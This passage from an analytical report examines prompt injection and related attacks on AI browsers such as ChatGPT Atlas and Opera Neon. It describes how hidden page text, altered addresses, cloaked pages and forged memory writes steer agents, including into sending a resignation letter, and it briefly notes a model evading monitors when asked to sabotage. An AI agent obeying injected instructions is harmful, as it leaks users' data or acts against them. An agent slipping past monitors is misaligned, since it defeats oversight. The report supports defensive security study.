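Opera says the report included a detailed demonstration but lacked written steps for reproducing the attack. Because it was rejected, the security team didn't see it until somebody came across it during a routine check of rejected reports. Three days seems long for an automatic rejection, so a person may have been involved, but Opera doesn't say.

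Once the team had the report, it produced a fix in under 11 hours, which is excellent by the standard of these disclosures. Opera's opening summary says that it addressed the attack "on the same day", but this is true only from the day it found the report, six days after Brave sent it. Opera was also somewhat lucky, because the check happened the day before Brave planned to publish.

### What a 10 per cent success rate means

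Opera rated the flaw as low-risk, partly because its staff could reproduce the attack in only 10 per cent of attempts. It attributed this to AI models being non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different results, and concluded that an attacker could not replicate the attack reliably.

Opera does not say how many attempts it made, and the uncertainty in the success rate depends heavily on that number. One success in ten tries would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 45 per cent for the true rate, while ten in 100 would give about 5 to 18 per cent.

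Taking the 10 per cent at face value, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. This assumes that each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, whatever happened in the others. That is reasonable if the outcome depends only on the randomness in the model's output, which is the explanation Opera gave.

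But Opera's earlier post had described another source of variation. Neon processed prompts differently depending on the model it chose for a task, which Opera said made an attack harder to repeat. Its models came mainly from OpenAI and Google. If one model followed the payload's instructions and another never did, a user whose requests always went to the resistant model would be safe however often the attack was repeated. The table shows how much this could affect repeated attempts against one user. In every column, the average success rate for a single attempt is 10 per cent.

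| Attempts against one user | Every user has a 10% chance each time | Half of users have a 20% chance each time, the rest none | One user in ten is always vulnerable, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

The 65 per cent figure could be too high for one person who keeps returning to the page. It is more reliable for ten unrelated users who each try once, because the attacker needs only one of them to be vulnerable.

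An attacker who wants many email addresses, and doesn't care whose, has even less need for the attempts to be independent. If 1,000 users ask for a summary of the page and the average success rate is 10 per cent, the expected number of successes is 100, whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence changes how far the actual number may be from 100. With independent attempts, it would usually be between about 80 and 120. If Opera moved everyone to a different model that morning, it could be close to zero or several hundred.

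Opera wrote that the attack "could not pose a consistent threat to large numbers" of Neon users. It may be right that the attack doesn't work consistently, but a thief who collects addresses in bulk loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

The 10 per cent figure also comes from one payload, which Brave wrote and Opera's staff then tried. A real attacker could install Neon, test different wordings in private and publish only the most effective one. Anthropic's tests of its browser extension are closer to this, because they use an adaptive "Best-of-N" attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. Opera does not report a comparable test. The AI Agent Index found no published safety evaluations of Neon and no outside testing, although Opera says its security team ran hundreds of penetration tests.

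### Where Opera's argument is stronger

Opera also rated the attack's complexity as high, because the attacker had to lure the user to a particular page and the user then had to give the right command. The attack itself was technically simple, since it consisted of some transparent text on a web page. But Opera is right that these two conditions reduce exposure, and they probably protected Neon's users more than the 10 per cent did.

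The 1,000 visits in the calculation above would be hard to get, because they must all come from Neon users who are logged in to their Opera accounts and ask for a summary. Suppose, for illustration, that a malicious page attracts 100,000 people, that one in 1,000 of them uses Neon, and that one in 20 of those asks for a summary. Only five people would then trigger the payload. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of working, the attacker can expect an average of only 0.5 successes, and has about a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one address.

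"Low risk" was a defensible rating in October 2025, because so few people used Neon and the demonstration took only an email address. It would get harder to defend as the number of users grew. An attacker could also improve the odds of reaching a Neon user by posting the link where early users discussed the browser. The "right command" was a request to summarise or analyse the page, which is one of the most common things to ask a browser assistant, so it seems a small obstacle once someone has opened the page.

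Opera advised users to be careful with untrusted sites and said malicious websites were "just as much a risk" in a regular browser. This understates the difference, because in a regular browser the same-origin policy would have kept the attacker's page from reading the user's Opera account page.

### How much the retest can establish

Opera called its fix preliminary and did not explain what it changed. It said it was considering further restrictions, including better separation of the user's prompt from the website's content, which Brave had been recommending since August.

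Chaikin and Sahib wrote that the flaw "appears to be patched" after their retest, but they don't say how many times they repeated the attack. At Opera's own figure of a 10 per cent success rate, a single retest would fail nine times out of ten even if nobody had fixed anything. Brave would have needed 29 failures in a row to bring the chance of missing an unpatched flaw below 5 per cent, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. It would have needed fewer if the attack had worked more often for Brave than for Opera, but Brave published no success rate.

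## ChatGPT Atlas: the attacks shown in its launch period

OpenAI released Atlas for the Mac on 21 October 2025, the same day Brave published its findings about screenshots in Comet. News stories often discussed the two together, but Brave's post did not mention Atlas. By 27 October, other researchers had published at least five demonstrations of attacks on Atlas, only one of which hid instructions in the text of a page.

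Atlas had a ChatGPT panel beside the page and an experimental agent mode, available to paying subscribers, that could click and type. According to Willison, the panel automatically received the page's content. OpenAI stated on its help page that the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, open other apps, use saved passwords, or read or change ChatGPT's memories of the user. Two of the attacks got around these limits without the agent breaking any of them.

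The table separates the harm that researchers demonstrated from the harm they or reporters said could follow.

| Demonstration | Kind of attack | Placement | Trigger and user's part | Harm shown | Harm only claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey text in a Google Doc | Hidden-text injection | A document the user opens | Ask for an analysis or summary | Atlas printed the attacker's words | Theft of money or private data |
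| Clipboard buttons | Ordinary web trick, with the agent clicking | The attacker's own site | Send the agent there, then paste and open a link | The clipboard's contents changed | Stolen logins |
| Malformed address | Another route to the model | A link that the user copies | Paste it into the address bar and press return | The agent opened a site the attacker chose | Phishing and deleted files |
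| Cloaked website | False content, without instructions | The attacker's own site | Ask about a person or rank candidates | A false profile and a distorted ranking | Smear campaigns and fake prices |
| Forged request to memory | Ordinary web flaw, followed by injection | The attacker's page, then ChatGPT's memory | Open a link while logged in, then ask for code | ChatGPT wrote a script that fetched outside code | Control of accounts and computers |

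### Grey text in a Google Doc

On launch day, a security researcher who posts as P1njc70r asked Atlas about a document in Google Docs. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks* that ChatGPT printed "Trust No AI" instead of a summary. The document contained a line of barely legible grey text instructing any assistant analysing the page to write those words, followed by three evil emojis. *ChatGPT Atlas prompt injection demonstration*, a short note on the post, places the line at the top of the document.

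The trigger was an ordinary request about the open page, much as in the Reddit attack on Comet. Using a Google Doc gave the attacker more freedom, because anyone who writes one can change the colour of the text, which people commenting on a website usually can't do. An attacker could share a document with the victim or add a line to one that a team already uses. Olejnik steered Comet through shared documents in a similar way.

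The demonstration shows that text in the document could steer Atlas's answer. ChatGPT didn't open another site or send any data because the payload didn't ask it to, so it is hard to judge how Atlas would have handled a more dangerous instruction, such as one to open the user's email. OpenAI said it had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions (Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). A request for a silly phrase may not have looked malicious, and the same model might have refused to open the email.

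The Register reproduced the attack, but neither its test nor the original came with a success rate. It also found that Atlas ignored plain instructions on a web page that Fellou followed. Atlas evidently obeyed some injected text and resisted other text, but two informal tests can't show why.

Rehberger told The Register that OpenAI's safeguards made attacks more challenging, but that a carefully written page could still make Atlas print an attacker's text or use its tools. The Google Doc supports his claim about printing text. Making Atlas use its tools is more serious, but none of the five demonstrations showed text on a page doing that.

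### Buttons that change the clipboard

The next day, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted a video of an attack through the clipboard, which holds copied text for pasting. Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025) explains that Pliny had rigged every button on their own website so that clicking it replaced the contents of the visitor's clipboard with a phishing link. When Atlas's agent clicked a button on the site, the user's clipboard changed without any notice.

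Pliny thought OpenAI had clearly trained the agent to recognise prompt injections, but that training didn't help because a script on the page copied the link straight to the clipboard without the agent seeing it. Fortune (2025) later misdescribed the attack, writing that words hidden in a clipboard link could manipulate the agent's behaviour. The link was meant for the user, and the attack did not require a model to read or obey it.

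Websites could already change a person's clipboard, but browsers generally allow this only right after a click. That is one of the safeguards that Iqbal says assume a person is present. People know when they have clicked a button, but in Atlas the agent clicked it, and the user might have been looking at something else.

OpenAI's rule against the agent opening other apps didn't cover clipboard changes either. Apps on a computer normally share one clipboard, so text a page puts there can end up in a document, a chat or a command line. Logged-out mode would have made no difference, because changing the clipboard doesn't require an account.

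Pliny's demonstration ended with the altered clipboard. To lose a password, the user would have to paste the link into the address bar, open it and log in to the fake site. Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, describes this as a possibility and adds that the fake site could also collect multi-factor login codes. Android Authority's claim that the user will be compromised the next time they paste is too strong, because a link pasted into a document does nothing until someone opens it. The link also disappears from the clipboard as soon as the user copies something else.

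Pliny also mentioned coding and banking, which seem more worrying than web addresses. People don't always reread the commands and account numbers they paste, and a mistake there can do immediate damage. A browser could prevent all this with ordinary code, for instance by blocking clipboard changes while the agent is in control, whereas a better detector of hidden text would not help.

### An address that Atlas read as a request

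Atlas had a single bar for web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. Most browsers turn text that isn't a valid address into a web search, but Atlas sent it to ChatGPT by default, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say*. On 24 October the security company NeuralTrust showed how an attacker could exploit this.

*OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) describes a string that starts like a web address, contains a formatting error and ends with instructions in English. The error prevented Atlas from opening the string as an address, so Atlas passed it all to ChatGPT as if the user had typed a request. In the demonstration, the agent then opened NeuralTrust's website.

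The user has to do more here than in the Google Docs attack. They must copy the string, paste it into the bar and press return. An attacker could make this more likely by putting the string behind a "Copy link" button, so that the user doesn't see it until after pasting. The instructions are visible at that point, but people tend to look only at the start of a long address.

In Jordà's demonstration, as in CometJacking, the model received the attacker's words as the user's own, so separating page content from user requests would not have helped. But CometJacking took only one click and stole private data, while Jordà's demonstration extracted none.

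Atlas treated Jordà's string as a prompt, which is a real flaw. He also wrote that Atlas applied fewer safety checks to such text, but the demonstration doesn't establish this. Any user may ask Atlas to open a website, so it would probably have opened NeuralTrust's home page under strict checks too. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Is Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* says that Atlas accepted the string as an address, but by Jordà's own account, the attack worked because Atlas rejected it as one.

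Jordà suggested two more harmful uses. One string could open a copy of Google's login page, and another could tell the agent to delete the user's Excel files from Google Drive. The fake login page is more plausible because it needs only the step he had already shown and a user who enters a password. Deleting files would take several steps in a logged-in account, and OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT to ask before many important actions. No test showed whether it would have asked before deleting the files. OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, nonetheless calls the flaw critical and lists data theft as another possible result.

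This should be one of the easier flaws to fix. Jordà recommended that the browser refuse an ambiguous address instead of turning it into a prompt, and that users choose explicitly between visiting a site and asking ChatGPT. An attacker could not get past either measure by rewording the instructions. Some people who mistype an address would see an error message, which seems a minor drawback.

NeuralTrust found the flaw and published it the same day. Its timeline lists no private report to OpenAI, so attackers could have read about the method before OpenAI had a chance to change the bar.

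### Websites that show AI tools a different page

SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a way to mislead AI tools without giving them instructions. When a program requests a web page, it sends a user-agent header, which is text that identifies the software. SPLX, an AI security company, set up a server that read this header and returned a different page to AI tools. The Hacker News (2025) compares this to search-engine cloaking, in which a site shows search engines a different page than it shows people to rank higher in the results.

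For the first test, SPLX invented a designer called Zerphina Quortane. People who visited her site saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI tools received a page that accused her of sabotaging products and listed made-up failures. Atlas and other tools repeated the accusations in their answers.

The second test used five invented job candidates. When Atlas's model read the résumés that people would see, it gave Natalie Carter the lowest score, 26 out of 100. SPLX then served AI tools a version of her résumé with inflated titles and achievements, and her score rose to 88, ten points above the next candidate.

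Between the runs, SPLX changed both the résumé and how the model received the files. It supplied the human-visible résumés as local files and let Atlas fetch the others from the web. The delivery method probably didn't matter, because the other four candidates received exactly the same scores both times, which suggests that the new résumé caused the change. Identical scores are a little surprising from a language model, and SPLX doesn't say how often it ran the test.

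SPLX wrote that the résumé test involved "No injection, no exploit". The model worked correctly on false information, and a candidate could get the same score by lying on a page everyone could see. Cloaking makes the lie harder to catch, because a recruiter who opened Carter's page to check would find the weaker résumé and might blame the model. SPLX's Ivan Vlahov told CyberScoop in *OpenAI’s Atlas browser — and others — can be tricked by manipulated web content* that to a user who clicks the link, "It feels like a hallucination."

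It is less clear how far the result applies to Atlas as a browser. On launch day, Willison found that Atlas sent the same user-agent header as Chrome on a Mac. A server that checks only this header can't tell an Atlas user from a Chrome user, so it would probably send both the version meant for humans. SPLX says the ranking came from Atlas's "retrieval mode", which probably means OpenAI's servers fetched the pages with a user-agent header that identified them as ChatGPT. If so, the cloaking worked on ChatGPT's search tools, which people could also use through Atlas. Someone who opened Carter's page in a tab and asked about it there would probably have got an answer based on the real résumé.

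Atlas's ordinary header did not fully protect it, because sites can recognise agents by other means. SPLX also warned, but did not demonstrate, that a cloaked page could carry hidden instructions. This would be a real prompt injection, and it would not need faint or transparent text, because human visitors would never receive that page. CyberScoop mentions smear campaigns and fake discounts as further possibilities, and the example of the invented designer makes smear campaigns quite plausible.

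### A forged request to ChatGPT's memory

On 27 October, LayerX announced what it called the first vulnerability affecting Atlas. NeuralTrust had published its own finding three days earlier. LayerX's flaw was in ChatGPT's website, so it affected people using any browser.

The attack used cross-site request forgery and took four steps:

1. The user is logged in to ChatGPT and opens a link to the attacker's page.
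2. That page makes the browser send a request to ChatGPT, and the browser automatically attaches the user's login cookie.
3. ChatGPT accepts the request as the user's own and saves the attacker's instructions in its memory, where it keeps facts and preferences for later chats.
4. The user later asks ChatGPT for something, and the model receives the saved instructions along with the question.

The attack therefore starts with an ordinary web flaw and becomes a prompt injection only at the last step. OpenAI had barred the agent from changing ChatGPT's memories, but the attacker's page sent the request directly, without using the agent. The page didn't need to read ChatGPT's reply, so the same-origin policy offered little protection.

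Closing the malicious page normally ends a page-based injection, but instructions saved to memory follow the account to other browsers and to a work computer. The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) reports that they stay until the user finds and deletes them. OpenAI could block the forged request with a conventional fix, but that alone would not remove instructions already saved.

In LayerX's demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT to write some code. ChatGPT produced a script with an added part that fetched more code from an outside server. ChatGPT also gave a mild warning, which LayerX thought a user could easily miss. LayerX acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes blocked such attempts.

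LayerX describes this as executing remote code, which usually means an attacker can run programs on someone's machine. The published example falls short of that because the user still had to download and run the script. Developers routinely run code from ChatGPT, often without reading every line, so the danger is real. But the example does not show the control over accounts, browsers and systems that LayerX says could follow. Its head of research, Michelle Levy, told The Hacker News that in tests the altered memory could also lead to data theft and greater access privileges. LayerX published no example of either and withheld the technical details. Withholding them was responsible, since LayerX had reported the flaw but not announced a fix, but it means outsiders cannot check the larger claims.

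Atlas was relevant because its users were logged in to ChatGPT by default, which met the first condition for the attack. LayerX also said Atlas did little to keep users away from malicious pages, and the company's most widely quoted figure comes from that claim.

Two other reports from the period also concerned conventional security. Pete Johnson, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, found that his copy of Atlas stored login tokens unencrypted in a file that any program on his Mac could read. CyberScoop reports that some users found the same problem, while others had encrypted tokens. According to SC Media, SquareX showed that a malicious browser extension could display a fake copy of the assistant's sidebar, first in Comet and then in Atlas. An attacker would need a program on the user's computer to exploit the first problem and an installed extension to exploit the second.

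### What the 5.8 per cent figure measures

LayerX opened 103 malicious pages in Atlas, all taken from real attacks on the web. Atlas stopped six of them, or 5.8 per cent, and let the other 97 load. LayerX had earlier run the same test on other browsers.

| Browser | Malicious pages stopped |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 53% |
| Google Chrome | 47% |
| Dia | 46% |
| Comet | 7% |
| Genspark | 7% |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 5.8% |

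The test measured whether each browser recognised and blocked dangerous pages. LayerX explains in its report on the earlier test that browsers typically do this by checking lists of known malicious sites or properties such as a missing security certificate. Dia, an AI browser, did about as well as Chrome because it used Google's Safe Browsing service, according to LayerX's comparison of AI browsers. So an AI browser can raise its score by adding a blocklist, without making its model better at resisting hidden instructions.

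The 5.8 per cent figure therefore does not measure the share of prompt injections that Atlas blocked, or how often one would succeed. A browser could block all 103 pages and still follow instructions in a stranger's Reddit comment, since no sensible blocklist includes Reddit or Google Docs. It could also load every page without its model following any of the instructions in them.

Phishing protection would still stop some of these attacks if it blocked the page they depend on. The clipboard attack would do its damage on a fake login page, and LayerX's memory attack starts on a page the attacker controls. But a blocklist works only after somebody has reported a site, and an attacker can put up a new site. Safe Browsing had missed both of the scam pages in Guardio's tests of Comet. Guardio's account is also hard to reconcile with Comet's 7 per cent, given how well Dia did with the same service,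 and LayerX's figures don't explain the difference.

LayerX also wrote that Atlas users were "up to 90% more vulnerable" to phishing, a claim CyberScoop repeated. The published numbers don't support this wording. Atlas let through 94.2 per cent of the pages, compared with 53 per cent for Chrome and 47 per cent for Edge. That is 78 per cent more than Chrome and about twice as many as Edge. LayerX may have compared the pages each browser stopped, since Atlas stopped 89 per cent fewer than Edge, but that doesn't measure how exposed Atlas users were.

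In LayerX's test, Atlas stopped six of 103 pages, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 12 per cent, far below the rates for Chrome and Edge. The rates for Comet and Genspark fall well within that interval, so the test doesn't support ranking Atlas below them. LayerX appears to have reused its earlier results for the other browsers, although phishing pages and blocklists change quickly. It also sells browser security and doesn't break down the 103 pages by type. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 percentage points between Atlas and either Chrome or Edge.

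At about the same time, hCaptcha, which makes tools for keeping bots off websites, asked browser agents to carry out 20 common kinds of abuse, such as testing stolen payment cards. The Hacker News reports that the agents attempted nearly all of them, and that Atlas would do risky tasks when the user described them as debugging. The user was the attacker in these tests, so the results don't measure how well an agent would protect its user from a hostile page.

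## How OpenAI defended Atlas

The day after Atlas launched, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, published a long statement on prompt injection. He called it "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to spend significant time and resources trying to hijack the agent. Willison had complained that the launch post mostly left the subject to a system card from July. On 22 October 2025, he quoted most of Stuckey's statement and found it the most detailed he had seen.

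### The safeguards Stuckey listed

Stuckey said OpenAI had attacked the agent extensively before launch and had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions. It had also built systems to detect and block attacks, he said, and could respond quickly to campaigns it discovered. Users could run the agent in logged-out mode. Atlas also had Operator's Watch Mode, which was supposed to pause the agent if the user left a sensitive tab.

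The table applies these safeguards to the five attacks that researchers showed in the launch period.

| Safeguard | What it could have limited | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Grey text in a Google Doc, instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory | The clipboard attack and the cloaked pages, which gave the model no instructions |
| Detection | The same two attacks, if the detector recognised the text | The same two attacks that training missed |
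| Rapid response | Repeated use of a known attack | The first victims |
| Logged-out mode | The deletion of Google Drive files, which NeuralTrust suggested but did not show | All five attacks as demonstrated |
| Watch Mode | The same deletion, if Drive counted as sensitive | The clipboard attack, which took place on the attacker's own site |

Logged-out mode did little against these five attacks because none of them needed the agent to act in a logged-in account. It would have been far more useful against an attack like the one on Comet, where the agent read a login code in the user's Gmail. Willison called the mode very smart, and he already worked this way with coding agents.

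Many tasks need an account, though. For logged-in mode, Stuckey recommended narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. Willison objected that this left security decisions to users, which he considered an unfair burden on almost anyone. The advice is also hard to follow, because even well-known sites such as Gmail, Google Docs and Reddit display text written by strangers.

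Willison tried Watch Mode on GitHub and a banking site, but it did not seem to start on either. Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application. That may not count as leaving the tab, but he saw no other sign of the mode. He was more positive about rapid response, since OpenAI can look for new attacks across all its users and shorten the time each one works.

### The figures in the July system card

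The Atlas launch post referred readers to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers an earlier product that browsed on OpenAI's servers. The card reports how often that product's model resisted attacks without help from monitors or confirmation prompts. Atlas, released three months later, ran its agent in the user's own browser, so these figures are at best a guide to how the Atlas model behaved.

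| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or attempted theft on synthetic pages, read as text | 99.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The last row is closest to Brave's attacks, in which the agent went to an account page to get the user's email address. ChatGPT agent failed a third of these cases, while the older Operator with o3 failed a quarter. The newer agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions but no better at protecting data. OpenAI does not say how many cases each test contained, so the two-point gap in the third row may be noise.

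OpenAI based the visual-browser tests on scenarios from its own attack exercises, and in the product an attack also had to get past the monitors, so a 67 per cent score does not mean that a third of real attacks would have succeeded. The agent was also supposed to ask the user before important actions. OpenAI reported that the agent did so 91 per cent of the time overall and 99.9 per cent before sending high-stakes messages. These confirmation tests, like Operator's, involved no attacker.

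### A model trained to attack the browser

On 22 December 2025, OpenAI announced a security update for Atlas. Its own automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections, and the update included a browser agent retrained to resist them. The process worked as follows:

1. A language model, acting as the attacker, writes a candidate injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text, then returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
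3. The attacker uses the record to revise its text and tries again, several times over, before submitting a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, makes the attacker more likely to repeat whatever worked.
5. OpenAI trains the browser agent against the best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that the agent currently fails to resist.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because a harmful task can take many steps, and the attacker may find out only at the end whether it succeeded. If an attack fails at the last step, the simulator's record shows where the agent became suspicious or lost track of the task, not only that the attack failed, so the attacker can still learn which steps worked.

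OpenAI does not show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, which gives its own attacker an advantage over theirs. Outsiders can still learn a good deal by experimenting, as Guardio did when it used Comet's network traffic to improve a scam page. OpenAI planned to reproduce real attacks it observed and feed them into the same process. It also planned to use the records to improve its monitors and the safety instructions in the model's prompt.

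### The resignation letter

In the example OpenAI published, the attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent finds the email, treats its instructions as authoritative and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

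The attacker needed only the user's email address. The user didn't have to open the message or ask about it, because an unrelated request was enough to make the agent read the inbox. The attack stole nothing, so a filter that detects private data leaving the browser would not have caught it. Checking each action against the user's request would have been more likely to work, since drafting an automatic reply doesn't involve sending a letter to the chief executive.

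In the same post, OpenAI tells users that agents are designed to ask before sending an email, but its account of the attack does not mention a confirmation prompt before the resignation letter was sent. OpenAI may have run the demonstration without that safeguard, or the injection may have defeated it. If the safeguard was off, most real users, who would have been prompted, would probably have seen the letter and stopped it. If the injection defeated it, the 99.9 per cent figure from July would be a poor guide to what happens under attack.

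### No success rates for the update

OpenAI wrote that this work improved the model's robustness, but it published no attack success rates for the Atlas agent from before or after the update. It also did not say how many attacks the automated attacker had found, or how often the new agent refused harmless requests. OpenAI's 2026 publications on prompt injection, discussed below, compare later models with one another and do not give these figures for Atlas.

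The claim is still plausible, because training a model on attacks that fool it should make those attacks less effective, and OpenAI had direct access to both the automated attacker and the model it attacked. It is harder to know whether the training helped against attacks unlike the ones OpenAI found. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI paper, warns that models trained on limited collections of attacks can quickly overfit to familiar patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. An automated attacker that keeps producing new attacks is meant to reduce this problem, but only a test with unfamiliar attacks could show how much it helped in Atlas.

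Some outside experts, including Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, doubted the approach for a different reason. Eriksen is quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) as saying that such testing could catch obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic". He wanted clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI had some limits of this kind, including logged-out mode, but the December update was mainly about the model.

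### Whether 99 per cent is good enough

OpenAI and its critics agree that some attacks will get through. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. Willison argued that this was no reason to trust the safeguards, because "in application security 99% is a failing grade" and a motivated attacker will find a way past a defence if there is one.

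The arithmetic supports him when an attacker can make many attempts. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 tries, and sending 69 emails costs almost nothing.

But OpenAI's position is stronger than this calculation suggests, because it can watch for repeated attempts and update its defences in the meantime. Even an attacker who tests payloads on their own copy of Atlas is sending them to a model that OpenAI runs. This makes it harder for an attacker who needs thousands of tries, but it helps less against one who happens to succeed early or disguises the tests as ordinary browsing.

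How much protection is enough also depends on what the agent can reach. People can tolerate a small chance of a wrong item in a shopping cart, but perhaps not the same chance of losing control of an email account. Stuckey hoped people would one day trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague or friend. Willison said he would let a friend use his logged-in browser because a friend who abused that trust would face social consequences, but an AI system can't be held accountable in that way.

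### Limiting what a successful attack can do

By March 2026, OpenAI was focusing more on limiting the damage from attacks. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filtering inputs is not enough, because the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. The example given is an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, which used an email about a company restructuring written in ordinary office language. In testing, the attack worked on ChatGPT 50 per cent of the time when the user made one particular request. According to OpenAI, filters that classify text as malicious or harmless usually miss such emails, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

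OpenAI analysed each attack as a combination of a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the agent, such as an email or a web page. The sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as opening a link that carries data to another server. An attacker needs both, so OpenAI could stop an attack at the sink even after the model had followed the attacker's instructions.

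A safeguard called Safe Url is designed to detect when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party through a link. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the step and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applied the same check to pages the agent opened in Atlas and to bookmarks.

Safe Url was aimed at a step common to Brave's attacks on Fellou, Neon and Comet's screenshot feature, in which the agent sent private data to an outside server. It would probably not have stopped the resignation letter, which contained no secret and went out as an ordinary email. Whether it would have covered a reply typed into a Reddit thread is unclear. OpenAI gave no figures for how often Safe Url catches a leak or interrupts a harmless visit.

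### What OpenAI measured in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a stronger automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used it to train its GPT-5.6 models. It trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of target models, so that each side had to adapt to the other. According to Wallace and colleagues, the targets earned rewards for resisting an attack and also for finishing the user's task. If only resistance were rewarded, a target could do well by refusing to do anything.

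GPT-Red can change one tool result, such as a search result, or a small set of files. It typically sees the user's latest message and can test a limited number of attacks on the target before submitting one. Someone who leaves a comment on a public page, as in Brave's Reddit attack, knows much less about what the user will ask, so in this respect GPT-Red's test is harder on the target.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from an earlier public competition. Against GPT-5.1, people succeeded in 13 per cent of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84 per cent. Part of the difference comes from being able to retry. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could query the target repeatedly. This is good evidence for Willison's view, since GPT-5.1 looked fairly safe against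 people but failed in most scenarios against an automated attacker that could keep trying.

The later models resisted these attacks much better. TechRepublic reports that indirect injections succeeded in 3.77 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives the same rate for Sol and 0.21 per cent for Astra. Again assuming independent tries, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of success against Astra, compared with about 18 against Sol.

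OpenAI had trained Astra with this same kind of attacker, so the result probably overstates Astra's resistance. A more informative evaluation by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0 per cent for Sol and 8.5 per cent for Astra. That is a large improvement, but 8.5 per cent is still high for an agent with access to someone's email. The set of attacks was also fixed, so the test did not measure how well an attacker could do by adapting to Astra.

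OpenAI's older tests were no longer useful by then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on the August versions of those models, gives Sol a perfect score against known attacks delivered through connected services. GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 99.8 per cent. OpenAI dropped this test from the Astra card because recent models were scoring at or near the maximum. A model could score almost perfectly against known attacks and still fail against new ones.

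The Astra card also gives some evidence on confirmation prompts. OpenAI tested its models on browser and computer tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted harmful outcomes with and without a policy telling the model when to ask the user.

| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
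| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a large difference to Sol, especially for transactions, but very little difference to Astra, which was already more careful. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks. These tasks mainly tested the agent's judgement, not its resistance to hostile pages, so they don't show whether a prompt would have appeared in the resignation attack.

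OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says the company now monitors all of Astra's tool use outside OpenAI for signs of misaligned behaviour. This might catch some hijacked agents. But the same document says Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage, and an injection is also a request to do something harmful. Wallace and colleagues made progress but still described robustness as "far from solved".

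### The end of Atlas

Most of these improvements never reached Atlas. The browser's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, record an update on 24 February 2026 that made the agent more persistent at tedious tasks, such as working through hundreds of emails. Two months earlier, OpenAI had advised users against broad requests to review their email. The update is consistent with that advice if the task is well defined, but an agent that reads more of an inbox also reads more text from strangers. As of July, the latest entry in the release notes was from 10 March.

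Before Atlas closed in August, OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* urged people to switch to the ChatGPT desktop app or a Chrome extension, because a discontinued browser may stop receiving security updates. The desktop app supports downloads and account logins when browsing. OpenAI had barred the Atlas agent from downloading files at launch, so the replacement appears to have dropped one limit that did not depend on the model's judgement. Now that Atlas is closed, outside researchers can no longer test how much the December update improved it.

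## How other vendors responded, and whether the attacks stopped

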